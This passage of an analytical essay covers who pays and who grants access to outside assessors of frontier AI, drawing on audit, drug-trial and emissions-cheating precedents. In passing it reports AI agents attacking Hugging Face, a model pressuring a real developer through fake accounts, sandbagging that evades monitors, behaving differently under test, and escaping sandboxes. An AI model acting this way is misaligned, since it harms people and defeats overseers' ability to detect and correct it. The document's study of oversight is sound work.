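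When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, reports this as a fall of 28%. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and mostly from their waste water. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 points, which could be due to chance. The board's enforcement habits probably explain this, since most polluters had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

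### What the experiment can't settle

Duflo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of who pays the auditor, because they changed the choice of auditor, the source and size of the fee, the rechecks and the bonus together, and had too few plants to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and if plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers even with rechecks.

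Gujarat was also a favourable place for the reform. The board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the old system produced unreliable figures, and the board could cut off a plant's electricity. Pollution is easy to remeasure because a second team can take a sample from the same pipe. Nobody has an instrument for rechecking a developer's claim that the risk of sabotage by its model is "very low", but a second team could at least repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests or read the same transcripts.

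Random assignment would be awkward for AI too, because few groups are qualified and each needs weeks to learn a developer's systems. For such complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. They warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and that over a longer period the recheckers might start colluding with the auditors.

The board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in January 2015. J-PAL's press release announcing the change, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, also promised that somebody would double-check the auditors' work. Four years later the board's officials were still only reading the reports, and nobody was repeating the measurements on site, according to 3ie, which had helped to fund the experiment and had no obvious reason to play down its success. Gujarat had therefore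 dropped one of the parts that the researchers thought necessary, and the experiment doesn't show how well the rest works without it. Officials in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but kept their old rules, under which companies certify themselves.

### Bias without fraud

Some of Gujarat's auditors made up their numbers, but a sponsor can also influence research in which every number is true. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

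Studies sponsored by the maker were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50% of the other studies reported that the product worked and 50% reached a favourable conclusion, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. The explanation probably lies in decisions that those checks don't cover. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with a good one at too low a dose, and report the result accurately. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*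 (2017) lists the framing of questions, the design of a study, the analysis and "spin" among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome. The reviewers also found that conclusions matched results less often in the sponsored studies.

Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay for a trial mainly when they already expect the drug to work, and they may often be right. The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence of bias "definitive". That seems too strong, because the reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

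Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite successful trials.

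The medical evidence is a closer guide to AI evaluation than Gujarat is, because an AI evaluator also has many honest choices to make, such as which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model and what result counts as safe. In fathomai's newsletter article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she works out what "good" means together with the client "a hundred percent of the time", because there are no clear standards. A client who helps to choose the test may get the result it wants without having to ask for it.

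### Three cars in California

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, asked West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. The university team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). European diesels were emitting far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, and the ICCT hoped the American versions would be clean so that it could show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible.

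In 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. On the official test cycle, in the California regulator's laboratory, the Jetta emitted half the limit and the Passat about a third.

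Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars or accuse anyone, and warned against generalising from three vehicles. But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) followed up. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and offered a recall. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Its software recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

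American law already required emissions testing after cars went on sale, both by manufacturers and by the EPA, which tested a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither caught Volkswagen's cheating, as Yacobucci (2015) pointed out to Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, and the European system missed it too.

The ICCT's money helped, because Volkswagen had no hold over the ICCT, and the team's result went against what the ICCT had hoped to show. It probably mattered more that the team didn't need Volkswagen's permission and could drive an ordinary car on an ordinary road, where the software didn't detect a test. Anyone can do something similar with an AI model on public sale, which is worthwhile because METR worries that models behave better when they detect a test. But outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model that it uses only in-house.

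### Free credits and future invitations

Wijk and colleagues accepted free model credits from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. The credits probably gave the company little hold over them, because METR could have afforded to pay the cost of about $400,000 itself. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Funding could not have bought the investigators OpenAI's permission to work in its offices, read unredacted transcripts and run its models faster than the usual limits allow. OpenAI had a right to redact and could also comment on the draft. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of some passages in response to its comments.

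METR's assessors wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. Worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of their drafting. That worry is partly public-spirited, because everyone learns less if developers stop inviting outside assessors. But it pushes a draft in the company's favor, as a Gujarat auditor's fear of losing a customer does, and readers can't see what the report would have contained without it.

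There is some evidence that assessors can withstand the pressure. METR published its harshest review of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, and by August its staff were working inside the company. One such case doesn't prove much, because there is no record when a company quietly stops inviting an evaluator. The investigators' openness about the pressure also counts in their favour. Gujarat's auditors disclosed none in their reports.

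### Five sources of money

| Who pays | Who picks the assessor | Who can exert pressure, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else next time |
| Philanthropists | The developer, by agreeing to let the assessor in | Donors, by choosing what to fund, and the developer, by refusing access |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund | The largest contributors, through the fund's managers or by threatening to leave |
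| Insurers | The insurer | The developer, by moving to another insurer |
| Government | A public agency | Ministers, through budgets and appointments |

In the commercial assurance business, developers normally pay their assessors. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told fathomai that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial, and he wants accreditors to supervise the firms. AI assurance does not yet have detailed rules on independence. Financial auditors have long had them, but those rules did not stop Arthur Andersen from overlooking signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which was also paying it millions in consulting fees.

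Philanthropic funding removes the developer's control over the money but brings in the donors' opinions. People who fund research on AI catastrophes probably already believe that catastrophes are likely, so any bias is likely to be towards false alarms. METR's published reviews show little of this bias so far, since METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pool. Leading developers would each pay in a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%:

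0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

That is about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, so a company couldn't punish a critical assessor by withholding a fee. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Rotation alone is a weak safeguard, since Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings even though the state already had a rotation system.

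The proposal's weak point is how the fund would start. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the founders and provide the first money. Contributions would be voluntary unless a law required them, so a company that disliked the results could stop contributing. The pool in the Gujarat experiment held research money, not the plants' own, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for an industry fund. Koivula and Tlaie also called the funding of independent assessors "brittle". That description fits METR less well since its recent fundraising, but it may still fit smaller groups.

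Having insurers pay the assessor is attractive because they lose money when the assessor misses something. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began as an association that more than 20 businessmen founded to inspect and insure boilers, after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. An insurer could charge a developer less for passing a credible assessment. But an insurer cares only about harm that it would have to pay for, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want clear liability laws first. They also note that AI risks, unlike those of cars, may be global. Insurers have the least reason to look for the worst dangers, because a disaster big enough to bankrupt an insurer costs it no less than one twice as bad.

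Governments can pay an assessor a steady salary whatever it finds, and can give it legal powers that no fund or insurer has. But government assessors are exposed to politics, as CAISI's silence and the cuts to the Pentagon's test office have shown.

Even an independent fund could pay an assessor whom the developer refuses to admit. Gujarat's plants could not legally refuse, and one that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year.

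## How much do outsiders need to see?

Outside assessors can test the products a developer sells even if it refuses them any other access. Such tests were enough to find the errors in face-analysis software, and they are enough to find many of the harms that AI does to its users. There are several levels of access between using the public product and seeing what an employee sees, and at each level assessors can find dangers they would miss at the one below.

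### Up the ladder

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems evaluators face when they have to wait for the public product. The product's filters hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of questions can make a proper statistical test impossible. Customers also already have access to any dangerous capability the testers find.

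A developer that lets testers try an early version through an online interface can fix faults before release, but the testers rarely get long. Apollo Research, an evaluation lab, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows why time matters. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and later found two previously unknown security weaknesses in the released version. Its team first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but further analysis showed that they were serious. If the team had run out of time before that analysis, it would have wrongly reassured OpenAI.

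Extra days don't help much with rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in 100,000, and a tester tries 10,000 prompts. The chance that the tester sees nothing wrong is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If a behaviour appears about once in 100,000 prompts, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a popular chatbot receives that many in minutes. Stephen Casper and others argued in 2024 that black-box access, which lets auditors only send prompts and read the answers, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, build on that argument. They say that sampling a model's answers can't give high confidence that a danger is absent, but that testers who can see the model's internal workings can search for the danger more effectively.

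Without opening up a model's internals, a developer can give outside testers a version with the safeguards removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to, and a version without refusals shows roughly how much harm a criminal could do if the safeguards failed. The model's chain of thought also helps testers tell a refusal from a failure. For METR's study of rogue deployments in early 2026, the four participating companies shared internal models and their raw reasoning. But a model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when told to underperform on a test, could evade monitors designed to catch this.

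With white-box access, testers can examine a model's internal activity, retrain it, and compare versions saved during training. Earlier versions can reveal things that the finished model no longer shows. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can later stop writing this down but still act as if it might be under test. Even with full access, testers can miss a danger. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model it calls Hacker-Opus, which was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

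Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, partial access to the internals for significant jumps in ability, and full access for the largest jumps. But someone has to know how big the jump is before deciding how much access to give, and at that stage only the developer does.

None of this shows an assessor how the company uses the model. Internal documents and interviews with staff show what tests the company ran, which incidents it had and what its engineers worry about. For the same study, METR sent the four companies a detailed questionnaire and learned things that were not in their public documents. But even accurate records can mislead. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Somebody would have had to examine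 the monitoring system in operation to find that gap beforehand.

### Working inside the company

Embedded assessors can do that because they have an employee's access to systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. METR ran three short trials in 2026, two of them with help from Redwood Research.

| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI, 29 July to 16 August |
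|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | One from METR | One each from METR and Redwood | Two from METR, one from Redwood |
| Length | Three weeks | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
| Subject | Monitoring and security of internal agents | Monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face |
| Published | Short notice, with details in May | Broad summary in October | Detailed report in August |

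At both companies, the assessors found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring. METR (2026) judged that none of those at Anthropic severely undermined the main claims of the company's risk report. Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours and had fixed some others by the time METR announced the exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the company said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

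These results are good evidence for embedding outsiders. In three weeks, one or two visitors found weaknesses that engineers who worked with the systems every day had presumably missed. The trials don't show which group is better overall, because nobody outside can tell how many other weaknesses the engineers had already found.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. On 18 September more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, assessors would control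 their own reports, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, that same day. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic chose Accenture and is building up the field with it, so Accenture looks like a second-party assessor. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, fits the letter's conditions better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, says that a METR team has employee-like access and will publish its results. SecureBio is another evaluator, and Anthropic was in early discussions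 with others, including Hugging Face.

There are no agreed rules yet for any of this. In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues break the problem into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of the company's own agents; limits on what those agents can reach; models' alignment | All three, as a minimum |
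| How do they gather information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access of a comparable employee |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer likes; at regular intervals; after set events; unannounced | Always present, with special investigations after serious incidents |
| On what terms? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
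| What do they publish? | Nothing; only that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears of serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee responsible for safety; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and government as a later addition |

In many of these choices, the option a company would accept more willingly gives a less useful result. A developer can plan around a fixed visit, but the assessors may run out of time just as they begin to understand its systems. If the developer chooses when to invite them, it may wait until it expects a good result. A regular schedule gives it time to clean up before each review, and an event-based review depends on the developer admitting that the event has happened. Inspectors of nuclear material and drug factories avoid these problems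 by coming unannounced, but AI companies would need time to vet visitors and set up their equipment.

Permanent assessors avoid the gaps between visits and can check that repairs last. They may also become friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' colleagues from outside the company periodically review their findings.

An exit clause could be the most damaging option. It would let a developer stop publication and disclose only that a review took place. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but developers would use the clause to withhold unfavorable reports, and the public could assume those reviews had found no problems.

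### What access costs

Companies worry that outside assessors will leak information, and METR has had security problems. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice partly because it was used to heavy traffic, and it had no spending limit because it wasn't paying for the credits.

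In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, an outside security researcher found that one of METR's public tools exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR had accidentally stored some sensitive data from AI models there too. It paid the researcher a reward and found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw. METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident, but calls both near misses. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

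The incidents are a better argument against sending secrets to an assessor's own computers than against embedding researchers at the company. In the monitoring trial at OpenAI, the researchers used company devices that never left the building, so METR had no secrets from the trial on its own computers for a thief to steal.

Embedded assessors may still overhear conversations or learn unwritten engineering tricks, and some companies fear that they will take this knowledge to a rival. Other industries have ways to reduce the risk. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined, and in patent lawsuits the other side's experts read source code on secured computers and take no copies. If assessors had to wait before joining a competitor, they might pose less risk than employees, who can sometimes move to one directly.

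Anthropic withholds the information it considers most likely to leak. It asked employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the basic designs of its models), according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. This protects a valuable secret, but some new architectures could make a model's reasoning harder to read, which would weaken one of the main ways of catching misbehaviour. An assessor who can't see the design may learn of such a change only from its effects.

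Embedding also takes staff time to vet the assessors, set up their accounts, accompany them and answer their questions, though much of this is like taking on a new employee. The burden may be heavier for the assessors, since few organisations can do the work and anyone placed at one company is unavailable to the others. Standard contracts and a single contact person at each company would save some of the effort.

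Legal exposure is harder to reduce. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an assessor's notes could become evidence in the same way. This is a practical concern, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control. An agreement can require assessors to warn the company of any legal demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. But Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear most of this risk, because assessors are there partly to find improprieties. While embedding is voluntary, only companies that admit assessors take on the risk.

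### What the host decides

A company that cooperates with outside investigators can still shape what they find. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. It said it started with 26 June because a model first took control of the package server that day, but the investigators had no remit to check this.

They and OpenAI settled on seven questions on 29 July, the evening the work began. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before for any inquiry of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was reasonable, but it was also the most likely to shift blame from the models to the test. The three topics on METR's list that matter most for predicting the next incident were left for later: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern,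 whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They could also state whether the redactions affected their conclusions, and they said that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

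The company also controlled how fast the outsiders could work. At their request, it raised the limit on their AI analysis from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third, which helped them get through the data efficiently. A less willing company could have refused the request.

The monitoring trial at OpenAI had stricter terms. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In METR's study of four companies, none of the companies could veto publication, although METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. How much a reader can trust a summary depends heavily on such terms, which differ between exercises even for the same assessor.

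### The October dismissals

An embedded assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identifies the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the Hugging Face investigators, and reports that the inquiry began after a September press article about Astra's design.

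In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company later spoke of a pattern of misconduct, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but gave no details.

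The researchers deny the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

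Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has published no evidence and some of the messages were set to disappear. Disappearing messages to an outsider would worry any security team looking for a leak. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed the person whose job was to talk to an assessor and didn't tell him what he had said wrong. His former colleagues can't tell from his dismissal which conversations are safe, and Wang fears they will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. Anthropic avoids that problem by naming the forbidden subjects in advance, whatever the merits of its list.

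Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to a contractor's than to an auditor's.

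The terms give Apollo's assessors much less access than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) According to an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches them, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice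 of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

The approved list is the most worrying restriction, because a company that chooses whom outsiders can interview is unlikely to choose people whose managers have overruled them. Engineers in that position were the people worth asking before the Challenger launch.

### Testers nobody invited

Most people who find a fault in an AI system have no agreement with its maker. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and others proposed two kinds of safe harbour for them, a legal one against lawsuits and a technical one against losing their accounts. The US government's cybersecurity agency already recommends the legal kind for ordinary software. It advises organisations to publish a policy, treat research that follows it as authorised, and commit not to sue the researcher.

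Protecting testers' accounts is harder. A tester who asks a chatbot for help with a poison looks like a poisoner, and the company's filters are supposed to stop both. The company could register testers in advance, but then it would again be choosing its own critics. A university or an independent body could vouch for them instead, and the company could restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. Some criminals would still pose as testers, so a safe harbour has to specify which methods it covers, and researchers will probably find that list too short.

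Testers also need somewhere to send what they find. The researcher who found the hole in METR's tool only needed to tell METR, which took the tool offline. But a flaw in a widely used AI model may affect dozens of products built on it, and a trick that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI is an attempt to replace today's incompatible forms with shared reporting, so that one report could reach all the companies affected.

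Software companies usually get a fixed period to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it. That custom will be harder to apply to AI, because a programmer can correct a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but a model's bad behavior may require retraining to fix and may come back. If the finder publishes too early, attackers learn how to exploit the flaw, and if the finder waits for a perfect repair, the public may never hear of it. Anonymous reporting would protect outside testers from retaliation and give employees who aren't on their company's approved list another way to report a danger, but most existing systems don't offer it.

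## Can allied governments act as outside assessors?

Governments also assess technology that their allies make. Their officials can hold security clearances, so a developer or an armed force can show them material it would never send to a university. Their agencies know how attackers work, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government testers with particularly deep expertise in national security. Allies' own people are also at risk. A British board investigated the Patriot missile because it had killed a British crew.

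An ally is a weaker assessor in other respects. British officials cannot order an American company to hand over a model. A government also needs its ally for trade, intelligence and defence, which gives it reasons to keep quiet about faults that a newspaper would report. The foreign regulators who grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did were better placed, because each controlled its own airspace and could ban the plane without Boeing's cooperation.

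### How Britain tests American models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest record of this kind of work. In October 2025 the government told Parliament in a written answer that the institute had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers. Testers switch off some safety filters and give the models access to the open internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Much of AISI's published work is about hacking. In April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

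On 1 December the institute published results from its hardest test yet, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. Each model started with a connection to the network and had to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the research department. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Some news reports gave a time of just over five hours, which was presumably its fastest run.

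The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models, which might do better with a bigger budget or a skilled person steering them. It is less clear that the findings are a minimum for an attack on a real company, because nobody was defending the test network, an important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

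The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had helped review the network's design. When the results came out, the centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A university might have been able to run the test, but its advice would have carried much less weight.

OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The results became public about two weeks after the model went on sale, so a test before release can help the developer in time but reach customers too late.

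The institute has also had its own accident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and found that AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations. In one case Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute was an insider in this accident, because it was running the agents and had given them internet access.

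Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they detect that they are being tested. A developer would obviously prefer the first explanation, so it is useful that a second group with its own tests is debating the question.

The institute publishes a good deal, including a *Frontier AI Trends Report* on models released up to October 2025, but not everything. When asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute early access, the government replied that it does not give a running commentary on the models under test. Readers therefore can't tell how many models the institute examined without reporting a result. Members of Parliament have faced delays too. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of a House of Commons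 committee complained that the institute took until September to confirm a meeting requested in July.

### The model Britain didn't get

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with strong hacking and biology skills, to a limited set of American organisations. In June a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to see Mythos and Fable, a more restricted related model, before release. The institute was not given access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

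Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic also said that it was working with the US government to widen access. The statement doesn't explain the restriction, but it shows that Anthropic had not singled out Britain. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had just received the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, and did not have 5.1 either.

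Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for the restriction, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request makes the suspicion about Mythos 5.1 much more plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

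The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a serious reason, because a model that finds security holes can also be used to attack systems, and GCHQ, like its American counterpart, hacks foreign targets. A senior official said that securing American systems first had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra that same month, unless American testers had already finished with it.

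The policy also meant that Britain missed Mythos 5.1, which went outside its test environment more often than its successor, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic later compared its models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping from a deliberately weak test environment. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 21% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Miles Brundage, who led the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal, called the British institute's absence a "worrying precedent" and noted that it has more capacity than CAISI. British testers could use Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sold to the public from the same day, but only with its filters on.

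On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied Washington for the change, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The institute then tested Anthropic's next model before it came out in November.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did the institute test it first? |
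|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes |

Allies could learn little about the American arrangement that had shut them out. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has a formally voluntary framework for government access to models before release but declined to make it public, and that organisations on both the left and the right wrote to ask for it. The administration may have shown the text to allied governments in private, though none has said so. That would be odd, because officials in one of the closest US allies were still guessing in September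 why a model hadn't arrived.

### Ten members and no powers

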